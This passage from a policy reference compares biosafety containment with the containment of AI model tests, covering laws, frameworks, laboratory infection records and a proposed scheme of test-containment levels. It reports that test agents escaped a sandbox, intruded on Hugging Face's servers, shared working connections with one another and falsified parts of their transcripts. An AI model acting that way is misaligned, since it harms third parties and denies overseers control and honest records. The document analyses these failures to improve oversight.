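All of these laws bind developers, but Irregular, METR and other evaluators have no duties under them, even when they build or run the test environment. This matters in cases like the UK AI Security Institute's test, where the institute itself chose to connect the agents to the internet.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposed US bills that would go further than current law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is too late to prevent an accident during testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion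 draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability extended to models under test, it would fit the Hugging Face intrusion better than current duties do, because it would not depend on a release or a capability rating. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

### Warnings and admissions

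In January 2025, METR warned that risk begins before release and said that past efforts, including its own, had concentrated on testing before public deployment. It argued that such testing suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger their buyers, whereas a powerful AI can harm the public while still inside the company, possibly even during training. METR compared developing such AI to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which needs strong security long before anyone deploys the result.

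METR recommended stronger internal monitoring, more openness about unreleased models, and tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used internally. Testing earlier is sensible, but it means running models with unfinished safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledged in October 2026. METR's examples of harm were theft, misuse by employees, and agents that sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. It did not discuss whether a capability test could itself cause an accident.

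*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* likewise compares AI companies to laboratories that test new pathogens. A carmaker can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without hurting outsiders, but a pathogen may leak if the laboratory doesn't control conditions such as air pressure. The post argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their best models and search the logs for worrying behaviour, and that they will probably soon need systems that can intervene while a model works. One reader thought test flights were a better comparison, because testing a plane eventually requires flying it, and it can then damage its surroundings. The laboratory is the closer match for most hacking tests, because those tests can run without the internet.

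After OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm". He expected a capable misaligned model to do harm during training or internal tests.

The same article shows that some people still treated the test environment casually. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, an evaluation company that had received a request for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He said one leading AI company dismissed this and suggested that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws by itself. This is one person's account of one conversation, but none of the three frameworks would clearly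 have ruled out the idea.

Both developers later admitted that their monitoring had gaps. In August, OpenAI said it had focused this monitoring on internal deployments and on the largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It considered these the riskiest because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not apply this monitoring to every run in which a model used tools, but the ExploitGym agents had the same combination of abilities and access.

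Anthropic made a similar admission on 31 August. Since April, it had put much of the company to work on security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had expanded its monitoring of internal agents. The company wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. It had also relied largely on the environment's configuration for containment, with no second barrier if the configuration was wrong.

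These admissions support the claim that current practice overlooked runs with reduced safeguards, although the developers knew that the runs needed containment and OpenAI had tried to provide it. The developers lacked a rule, as binding as the rules for releasing a model, that made someone responsible for checking the containment, watching the run and stopping it.

OpenAI has said it will extend its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and reported that the company was working on a framework for this. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxed environments as the main protection during research. Both companies have also tightened their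 testing practices since July. But a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than a commitment in its framework, and in California only breaking the framework clearly risks a fine.

The table compares the current instruments, leaving out duties to report incidents.

| Instrument | Duty before release | Models with safeguards removed | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Protect weights; publish analyses of unusually risky internal models | Covered only if internally deployed and risky enough | No requirement |
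| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Safeguards during development for models rated Critical | No separate rule | No specific standard for capability tests |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Protect weights; assess some high-risk internal deployments | Deployment safeguards not required during development | No requirement |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use | No exemption, but tests by outsiders don't count as deployment | No standard; framework must cover security of unreleased weights |
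| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, from 1 January 2027 | No separate rule | No standard |
| EU AI Act | Reduce risks from development, but most testing before a model reaches the market is excluded | No separate rule | No standard |
| EU code of practice | Assess risks throughout the model's life | Evaluators should have access to them | Sandboxes, to stop models from copying out their weights |

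## What records of laboratory infections show

Biologists have more than a century of published containment failures to learn from, while AI developers have less than a year. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study of 50 cases of typhoid caught in laboratories since 1885. The study explained only 23 of them. In 16 of those, the worker had been sucking liquid into a glass pipette by mouth.

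Later records cover many more microbes and countries but show a similar pattern. Investigators often can't explain an infection, and when they can, the cause is usually an ordinary lapse in handling.

### Infections without an accident

In the first large survey of laboratory infections, the American researchers Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories, including hospital, university, veterinary and industrial ones. In 1951, they reported 1,342 infections with 69 pathogens, and 39 deaths. Only a third of the cases had appeared in the scientific literature.

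Few of the recorded laboratory infections followed an accident that anyone had noticed. *Microbiological Safety* (Reitman and Wedum, 1956) puts the number at 215, or 16%. By 1976, Pike had extended the collection to 3,921 cases, and the share that followed a noticed accident was still below 20%.

Safety staff at Fort Detrick, the US Army's centre for biological research, investigated 90 illnesses from 1953 to 1957 exhaustively and on the spot. At least 65% remained unexplained, according to Wedum's *Laboratory Safety in Research With Infectious Aerosols* (1964). Although questionnaires miss accidents that people forget or hide, closer investigation might therefore have left many of the other cases unexplained too.

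Wedum also lists 51 infections among Fort Detrick staff who studied airborne microbes, 28 of them unexplained. Seven of the other 23, the largest group, were in people who had removed things from a test chamber too early or without cleaning them properly. Only seven of the 23 involved breaking the laboratory's rules, so following the rules perfectly would have prevented less than a third of the explained infections.

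Reitman and Wedum had already found a likely source for many of the rest. They placed air samplers around people doing routine bench work with easily identified test microbes, and counted the colonies that grew from what the samplers caught. Opening one sealed tube of freeze-dried bacteria produced 86 colonies on average. Taking the lid off a blender straight after mixing produced too many to count. According to Wedum, ten organisms are enough to infect most unvaccinated people with tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease. A worker could therefore breathe in an infectious dose while doing a routine task in the usual way, without noticing anything wrong.

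Barriers close to the work mattered most. Reitman and Wedum wrote that the most important source of infection for a technician was "within 12 inches of his nose". At Fort Detrick, the system that sterilised a laboratory building's exhaust air sometimes failed for weeks or months, but nobody became infected while the safety cabinets still cleaned their own air.

### Reviews of published cases

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports for laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths, and attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors.

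That percentage depends heavily on one bacterium. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, infected 154 of the 309 people, 109 of them in a single American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. The researchers classed 150 of the 154 cases as procedural errors. Without this bacterium, the share falls to about 41%:

(214 − 150) ÷ (309 − 154) = 64 ÷ 155 ≈ 41%

Their definition of a procedural error is also broad. It covers suspected and confirmed breaches of procedure, as well as poor training and the wrong protective equipment. This partly explains why they list only 9.1% of causes as unknown, whereas Sulkin and Pike could trace so few infections to an accident.

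*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) searched more widely and found 712 infections, more than twice as many, though it covered only three more years. It concludes that most causes are unknown or under-reported. The evidence supports saying that ordinary lapses are the most common known cause, but not that they cause 69.3% of all laboratory infections.

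Blacksell and colleagues separately counted 16 escapes, in which a microbe got out of the equipment or rooms meant to hold it. Most led to no known infection. The main exception was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, where 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, after a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant. Engineering failures were less common, but one released foot-and-mouth virus through old, damaged drains at a British site in 2007 and contaminated nearby farms.

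*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving the most dangerous microbes, compiled from news stories, books, government documents and scientific papers. The list includes biological attacks and weapons tests as well as accidents, so it can't give an accident rate. It is more useful as evidence of how much goes unrecorded, since an earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71.

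Manheim and Lewis attribute this to incentives. Workers expect blame, laboratories may lose funding, and governments want to avoid embarrassment. Most known incidents came to light only in retrospect, often because someone else revealed them. OpenAI's case was similar, since Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI suspected its own agents.

### Canada's compulsory reports

Canada has better data because any facility that handles microbes in risk group 2 or above needs a licence and must report every exposure incident to the Public Health Agency of Canada, even if nobody becomes ill. An exposure incident occurs when someone touches or comes close to infectious material or a toxin in a way that could make them ill.

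*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, but only 361 were confirmed exposure incidents. Another 355 were incidents without exposure, such as when a laboratory discovered it had grown a microbe it was not licensed to hold. The agency ruled out 101 reports, and the remaining 111 were other notifications, such as notices of planned building changes that could affect containment.

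The table adds 2023 figures from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) and 2024 figures from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Active licences | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51.5 |
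| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 94.4 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 61.2 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 39.0 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 42.8 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 39 | 37.2 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 63 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 |

The 71 incidents in 2024 affected 132 people. The rate of 67.5 was above the 2016–2023 average of 55.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant rise would not prove that laboratories had become less safe, because the count depends on reporting too:

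reported incidents = actual incidents × share that laboratories report

The rate rose by about 22%, from 55.5 to 67.5. If laboratories had gone from reporting 70% of their incidents to reporting 85%, the rate would have risen by 21% with no change in safety. These shares are hypothetical, but Nafees and colleagues mention an on-site inspection in 2023 that uncovered unreported incidents going back as far as 2016. They also think the pandemic may have lowered the earlier counts by changing how much laboratory work people did.

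Comparing reported exposures with infections, which are harder to overlook, can help distinguish better reporting from worse safety. If only reporting had improved, reported exposures should rise while infections stay level. But Canadian laboratories reported four suspected or confirmed infections in 2023 and three in 2024, too few to settle the question.

Licences are also a crude measure of how much work laboratories do. Private companies held about half of them in 2023 but reported only four of the 63 incidents. Companies may be safer, handle microbes less often or report fewer of their incidents, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* that the system records the people affected but not the whole workforce.

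### From exposure to infection

Most laboratory exposures cause no infection. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) followed up all 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 36 (3.4%) had a suspected or confirmed infection or developed antibodies that indicated one.

American figures support the same conclusion. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of them involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else.

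The Canadian 3.4% is not a general estimate of how often an escaped microbe infects someone. Laboratories report exposures as a precaution, and after a single mistake they may report everyone in the room. In 2023, for example, 11 people in one hospital laboratory may have inhaled *Brucella* that the laboratory did not know it had. But an exposure that nobody notices is recorded only if someone becomes infected.

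This may be why the route of exposure was unknown for 30.6% of the infected people but only 9.9% of the others. Only 11% of the infected had preventive treatment within a week, compared with 30% of the others, perhaps because nobody knew that they needed it. With only 36 infections, we can't tell how many earlier treatment would have prevented, but noticing an exposure at least gives doctors a chance to act.

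### Root causes

After each exposure incident, the Canadian laboratory investigates and reports one or more root causes and what it changed. The last column of the table gives the share of 2023 incidents with each cause in which the laboratory took corrective action of the same kind.

| Root cause | Examples | Share of incidents, 2024 | Matching corrective action, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | Cutting a corner, a slip, a lapse of concentration | 62% | 61% |
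| Written procedures | Missing, wrong for the task or not followed | 38% | 83% |
| Equipment | Broken or unsuitable | 34% | 50% |
| Training | Missing or wrong for the task | 32% | 79% |
| Management and oversight | Weak supervision, auditing or risk assessment | 28% | 65% |
| Communication | Absent or unclear | 25% | 80% |

The shares for 2024 add up to more than 100% because laboratories cited an average of 2.35 causes per incident. A typical exposure therefore involved a person's mistake and at least one weakness in the system they worked in. In response, laboratories rewrote procedures more often than they replaced equipment, perhaps because rewriting is cheaper.

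"Human factors" include managers' decisions, such as allowing too little time to do a job safely, as well as workers' own errors. How often people cite them depends partly on the reporting form. In March 2018, the agency added specific examples of human factors to the form, and human factors rose from 13% of all cited causes in 2017 to 22% in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues think the examples may have helped people recognise their own part in an incident.

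El Jaouhari and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each cause statistically. Each additional human-factors citation in a month was associated with 1.11 times as many incidents, and each additional citation of a procedural problem with 1.13 times as many. But months with more incidents have more causes to cite, so this is weak evidence about what produces incidents. The study found no link between incidents and years of experience. Experience does not reliably protect people. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infection incidents, and most of the people in them had worked with pathogens for years.

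Two common problems in the written descriptions from 2024 were handling cultures outside a safety cabinet and wearing too little face protection. Both involve the barriers nearest the worker, which Reitman and Wedum had considered the most important almost 70 years earlier.

### The SARS escapes

Between August 2003 and April 2004, workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in laboratories studying the virus that causes it. The epidemic had ended by then, so these cases were easy to notice. Each infection began with a failure at a different step of the laboratory work.

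A student in Singapore caught SARS while working with West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory. The laboratory had failed to keep the two viruses apart, and the student's sample contained both. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) lists poor training, poor record-keeping and faulty equipment among the laboratory's problems. Blacksell and colleagues count 84 people exposed, but only the student became infected.

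The Taiwanese case happened during the cleanup of a spill in a military laboratory at BSL-4, the highest biosafety level. A researcher found leaked waste in a transport chamber, opened the chamber and cleaned it without adequate protection. Once he had reached inside, the laboratory's other barriers could not protect him. He exposed 74 people, none of whom caught the disease.

The Beijing escape was the worst. Staff moved virus from a high-containment laboratory to a BSL-2 laboratory after a treatment meant to kill it, but nobody had confirmed that the treatment worked. According to Manheim and Lewis, two researchers became infected and the virus spread outside the laboratory. One researcher's mother died, and hers was the first case identified. Sources disagree about the total, but Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed.

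In Singapore and Beijing, people handled live SARS virus because they were mistaken about what their samples contained. Testing the samples would have exposed the mistake in both places. Anthropic's incidents began with a similar false belief, as the company and its partner both thought the test environment was offline.

### What carries over to model tests

The main causes of the AI incidents would fit into the Canadian table. Anthropic and Irregular had a communication failure. AISI had a weakness in risk assessment, because it kept an old decision about internet access after models had become more capable. OpenAI's case fits less well because its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, although the shared login and the advice to let the June run continue were ordinary mistakes. The laboratory record still suggests checking ordinary things first, such as whether an environment that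 people call closed is in fact closed.

Laboratory exposures outnumber infections, which suggests counting more than breaches in model tests. The closest equivalent of an exposure is a run in which the model had a way out of the test environment, whether or not it used it. AISI could report both the number of such runs and the number of breaches, because all its agents had internet access. Anthropic searched its runs for harm and has not published how many were actually online. If environments with a way out outnumber breaches as exposures outnumber infections, most chances to find a fault come before any harm. OpenAI had several such chances in May and June.

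AI testers should be able to explain more of their failures than biologists can. The investigators at Fort Detrick could not replay an infection, but Anthropic restarted its incidents from chosen points and changed one detail at a time. Explaining failures this way requires complete and accurate records that someone reads. In 2026, Anthropic at first overlooked some of its transcripts, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs.

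### Where the comparison breaks down

A crack in a laboratory wall may do no harm for years, because microbes do not search for a way out and nothing carries them to it. But an AI agent whose task is blocked may test every connection it can find, and OpenAI's agents told one another which ones worked. A small opening that would rarely matter in a laboratory can therefore become the most likely route out of a sandbox.

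This also makes old rates a poor guide to the risk from AI models. Wedum's measurements are still useful because the bacteria that cause typhoid and tularaemia have changed little since his time. But models improve within months, and an environment that contained one may not contain its successor, so no survey of past tests can give a stable figure comparable to Canada's 3.4%.

Laboratory and AI testing mistakes also differ in how often they happen and how much each one affects. Suppose a technician does 50 manipulations a day and makes a serious slip in one of every 1,000, or one every 20 working days. The average Canadian laboratory incident in 2024 affected about two people. A tester sets up an environment far less often and so has fewer chances to slip, but thousands of runs may then share the same fault at once. Laboratory records count individual mistakes at the bench, so they contain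 little about failures of this kind.

AI incidents also leave less time to respond than laboratory exposures do. In 2024, Canadian laboratories took a median of five days to report an incident, and preventive treatment can still work in the days after an exposure. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours.

Microbes are harder to contain than AI models in one respect, because they reproduce and can keep spreading from person to person outside the laboratory, as the SARS virus did in Beijing. The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on their developers' or testers' computers and did not copy their weights elsewhere, so ending the runs ended the attacks. Ending a run would not be enough if the model had copied itself to machines that its developer could not switch off.

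## How laboratories choose a containment level

Before anyone opens a sample of a dangerous microbe, the laboratory has to decide how much protection the work needs. The standard American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish together. BMBL describes four biosafety levels, but its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means that a laboratory chooses a level by assessing each planned piece of work rather than by looking up the microbe in a list.

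### Assessing the microbe, the work and the people

Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, begins its assessments by considering how harmful a microbe is, who could catch it, and how it could reach them.

A microbe's risk group is the usual summary of how harmful it is. Wedum proposed four levels of risk in 1969, and NIH, the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) later adopted the scheme. Garbuglia and colleagues give the current definitions. Group 1 microbes don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease that is sometimes treatable, but they pose a low risk to the community. Group 4 microbes cause disease that usually has no treatment, and they pose a high risk to both the individual and the community.

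A risk group combines several traits into one number, and a pathogen may not match every part of its group's definition. NIH puts SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in group 3, even though that group's definition includes a low risk to the community.

Laboratories can also be wrong about which microbe they have. In 2014, a CDC laboratory contaminated a culture of a mild bird flu virus with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain, then sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. The second laboratory worked in high containment, but one that had chosen its precautions for the mild virus might not have had enough protection against H5N1.

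Laboratories next consider what people will do with the microbe. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) treats risk as a combination of how likely an exposure is and how bad its consequences would be. Spinning or blending a liquid makes exposure more likely because it can release fine droplets that people breathe in. A microbe's ability to infect in small doses makes the consequences worse without making exposure more likely. A larger volume or a higher concentration increases both the likelihood of exposure and the severity of its consequences. Animals can bite, scratch and contaminate their bedding, so BMBL has a separate set of levels for animal work, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains.

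WHO's examples show how much the procedure matters. The first five rows of the table concern the same kind of microbe, which spreads through the air, infects in small doses and responds to treatment. "Core requirements" are WHO's basic precautions for all laboratories. A safety cabinet is an enclosed, ventilated workspace.

| Work | Exposure | Consequences | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
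|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a sample whose microbes are already dead | Unlikely | Negligible | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Looking at a smear under a microscope | Unlikely | Moderate | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing the microbe on a solid medium to test antibiotics | Possible | Moderate | Medium | Core requirements, respirator | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to study the strain | Likely | Moderate | High | Core requirements, safety cabinet | Low to medium |
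| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | Possible | Severe | High | Core requirements, safety cabinet, respirator | Medium |
| Similar work with a microbe eradicated worldwide | Likely | Severe | Very high | Maximum containment | Medium |

The laboratory must also consider its staff and building. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending on their experience. But El Jaouhari and colleagues found no link in Canada between experience and incidents, so it seems wiser to test people's skills than to count their years in the job. Stony Brook University, summarising BMBL's steps, expects laboratory directors to make sure that staff can recognise hazards and handle emergencies.

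WHO's list of building problems includes unreliable electricity, which can stop the ventilation, and cracked benches, which are hard to disinfect. Extra precautions can also increase risk. Several layers of protective clothing, for example, make people clumsier and may be hard to take off without spreading contamination.

### The four biosafety levels

The laboratory then chooses a biosafety level (BSL). Each level includes the requirements of those below it, so the table lists only what each one adds. The table is based on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, except for the building features for BSL-1 and BSL-2, which come mostly from Lab Manager.

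| Level | Typical microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood, not known to regularly make healthy adults ill | Training, handwashing, no eating or drinking, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves, laboratory coat | Sink, adequate lighting |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease, moderate risk | Limited access, occupational health programme | Safety cabinet for work that may splash or release droplets | Self-closing doors, eyewash, autoclave (a steam steriliser) available |
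| BSL-3 | May cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Stricter access, live samples leave only in double containers | Safety cabinet for all work with live microbes, solid-front gowns, respirators as needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, yearly testing |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal, spread through the air, no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

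The difference between BSL-2 and BSL-3 is especially important in practice because BSL-3 requires controlled airflow, and a laboratory may have to rebuild a whole suite of rooms to provide it. The safety cabinets and staff training used at BSL-2 are easier to add to an existing laboratory.

ASPR's *Risk Groups*, a US government guide, describes the risk group as the primary but not the only consideration in choosing a level. The virus that causes COVID-19 belonged to risk group 3, but during the pandemic the CDC advised BSL-2 for routine diagnostic tests on patient samples and BSL-3 for growing the virus. A swab holds a limited amount of virus, and the chemicals that prepare it for a genetic test usually leave the virus unable to infect. Growing the virus produces far more of it, alive and concentrated. When WHO announced its new manual, it pointed out that people were also doing rapid tests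 outside laboratories.

Some laboratories use a level between BSL-2 and BSL-3, called "BSL-2+", which typically means BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 building. BMBL doesn't define this level, so two laboratories that claim it may have quite different precautions.

### Who approves the level

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the research, usually assesses the risk and proposes a containment level. According to *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of BMBL, biosafety professionals and institutional committees share the responsibility. A biosafety officer oversees safety across the institution. A biosafety committee reviews proposals and should include people from different jobs and scientific fields.

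BMBL strongly recommends outside review of the investigator's choice, and regulators or funders may require it. NIH, for example, requires institutions it funds for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to have a committee of at least five people, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. For this research, the committee sets the containment level, and the investigator can't overrule it.

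These people's interests can conflict. The investigator knows the experiment best but has the most to lose from a higher level, which may mean waiting for space in another laboratory and working more slowly. The biosafety officer has less at stake in the results, but works for the same institution and relies on the investigator to describe the work accurately. Committee members may review a colleague who will later review them. WHO calls the committee an independent review group that reports to senior management, but senior managers also want the grants the research brings in. A funder can refuse to pay, but it may want the results as much as the investigator does.

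Under WHO guidance, each organisation must also decide, within national law, how much remaining risk is acceptable. WHO warns against accepting more risk just to save money, and says work should not go ahead if the laboratory can't pay for the precautions it needs. This is sound advice, but the people who have to follow it would lose the project by doing so.

WHO considers a yearly review adequate for most approved work, with an extra review after an incident or a change in the staff, procedures, equipment or building. Events outside the laboratory can also change the risk. When a disease disappears from a region, fewer people in it are immune, so an escape could spread further.

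### Unknown, weakened and altered microbes

Laboratories sometimes have to choose precautions before anyone has identified the microbe. For samples from an unexplained outbreak, WHO advises laboratories to treat everything as infectious and to narrow the possibilities by asking for the patient's medical details, where the sample came from, and any evidence of how the disease spreads and how often it kills.

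Sending every unknown sample to BSL-4 would be impossible, because hospital laboratories receive such samples every day and counts of the world's BSL-4 laboratories range from 43 to 110. BMBL does assign BSL-4 to microbes that are related to known BSL-4 microbes and have an unknown risk of transmission. For most other samples, a laboratory can lower the risk by limiting its work, for instance by killing the microbe before testing and not trying to grow it until more is known.

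Using a weakened strain is one of WHO's standard ways to reduce risk, and it can justify a lower containment level. BMBL recommends BSL-3 for yellow fever virus but allows BSL-2 for the strain in the yellow fever vaccine. However, a strain that is harmless to most people may still harm some. In 2009, Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after becoming infected with a weakened strain of plague that he studied. The strain was weak because it had trouble taking up iron. Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron, which probably allowed the bacteria to grow. WHO's manual includes the susceptibility of individual staff in the assessment, but a laboratory can't account for undiagnosed conditions.

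A laboratory can also move work to a lower containment level by killing the microbe first, provided the treatment works. Treatment failed in the Beijing SARS escape, and again in 2014, when CDC staff did not properly inactivate anthrax bacteria. BMBL's sixth edition added an appendix on how to inactivate microbes and check that they are inactivated.

For a genetically modified microbe, the natural starting point is the risk group of the unmodified microbe, adjusted for the change's likely effects. Scientists sometimes predict those effects wrongly. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had added a mouse immune gene to mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but a similar surprise in a human virus could have left the researchers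 with far too little protection.

Other experiments deliberately make a microbe more dangerous to learn what might happen in nature. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published work on altered H5N1 viruses, and hybrids carrying an H5N1 gene, that spread between ferrets through the air. The containment level for such an experiment has to suit the most dangerous microbe it might plausibly produce, because the new virus exists before anyone can measure its properties. The teams had worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions, but Canada decided that year that such viruses needed its highest containment level.

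An experiment may not be worth doing even at a higher containment level. For work at maximum containment, WHO calls for periodic reviews to confirm that the scientific benefits still outweigh the risks. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a separate review of proposed projects, so a funder could reject an experiment that a local committee would have allowed.

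### The dispute over fixed levels

Earlier editions of WHO's manual used risk groups and biosafety levels. The 2020 edition replaced the numbered levels with case-by-case assessment. Every laboratory meets the core requirements, which WHO expects to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work. Riskier work needs "heightened control measures", which the laboratory chooses for the particular danger, such as a safety cabinet if a procedure releases droplets. Very little work needs maximum containment.

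WHO's main reason was that people had come to assume that a microbe's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level, although the real risk also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. WHO also cites reviews that attribute most laboratory infections to human error and fewer to faulty engineering. If the reviews are right, a laboratory that spends its whole budget on the building may neglect training that would prevent more infections. The work had also changed, because modern genetic tests often make it unnecessary to grow large amounts of a microbe.

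Cost is an important part of WHO's argument. A poor country that believes it needs a BSL-3 building to test for a disease may not test at all. WHO wants laboratories to be able to choose precautions they can afford and maintain, which could make diagnosis and research more widely available.

The case for fixed levels is that they are easier to apply consistently. WHO's examples show how difficult consistent assessment can be. WHO rates exposure as "likely" for growing less than 50 ml of a microbe but only "possible" for growing more than 10 litres, although its manual says that larger volumes make exposure more likely. Better equipment for large cultures may explain the difference, but the examples don't give a reason. Two competent assessors could easily rate the same work differently, and one who wanted the project to go ahead could find reasons for the lower rating.

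Case-by-case assessment also needs experts, who may be scarce in the countries that WHO most wants to help. Garbuglia and colleagues report that of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. They favour greater international standardisation and an independent body to audit laboratories. But relying on the BSL-3 label has a weakness too, since they cite a report that not all BSL-3 laboratories give the same protection.

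Countries recommend different containment levels for the same virus. WHO and the CDC place Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in risk group 4. For diagnostic work, Sweden, Italy, the United Kingdom and several other European countries recommend BSL-4, the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Some of this variation may be reasonable. Laboratories can often kill the virus before testing a sample, and WHO considers a microbe less risky to handle where it already circulates, as this one does in Turkey and Bulgaria. But local circulation can't explain why the United States, where the virus doesn't circulate, accepts a lower level than Italy.

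These countries disagree even though they all use numbered levels, so fixed levels don't guarantee consistent decisions, but they do make disagreements easy to see. If each laboratory chose its own combination of precautions, an outsider would have to read every risk assessment to find out whether one laboratory was taking much greater risks than another.

The American and WHO approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. Both begin with an assessment of the work, and WHO still sets a minimum for every laboratory and very strict conditions for the most dangerous work. They differ mainly on work between those extremes, for which an American laboratory chooses BSL-2 or BSL-3 and may add precautions, while a laboratory following WHO chooses its own combination of precautions. It is hard to tell from infection records which approach works better, because many countries don't require laboratories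 to report incidents. WHO's approach seems better suited to routine diagnosis, where too strict a rule could stop patients from getting tests. For experiments that could start an epidemic, a fixed minimum seems safer, because a mistaken or self-interested assessment could harm people far outside the laboratory.

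## Choosing a containment level for a model test

A biologist planning an experiment can choose from four published biosafety levels, but there doesn't seem to be a similar scheme that matches the containment of an AI model test to its risk. Developers and researchers have published many graded schemes for AI, most of which grade a model, its users or its training data. The four-level scheme below is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tried it, and its thresholds are rough judgements.

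### Earlier steps

Essays on AI regulation have compared BMBL's principles one by one with possible equivalents in AI. They suggest handling riskier models more strictly and publishing summaries of each model's hazards, like those BMBL provides for individual microbes. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also borrow from the biosafety levels. Both approaches tie precautions mainly to the model, whereas BMBL ties them to the planned work.

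The most detailed borrowed scheme is for pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts this data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of concern; this level covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
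| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics choose hosts, cross into new species or evade detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
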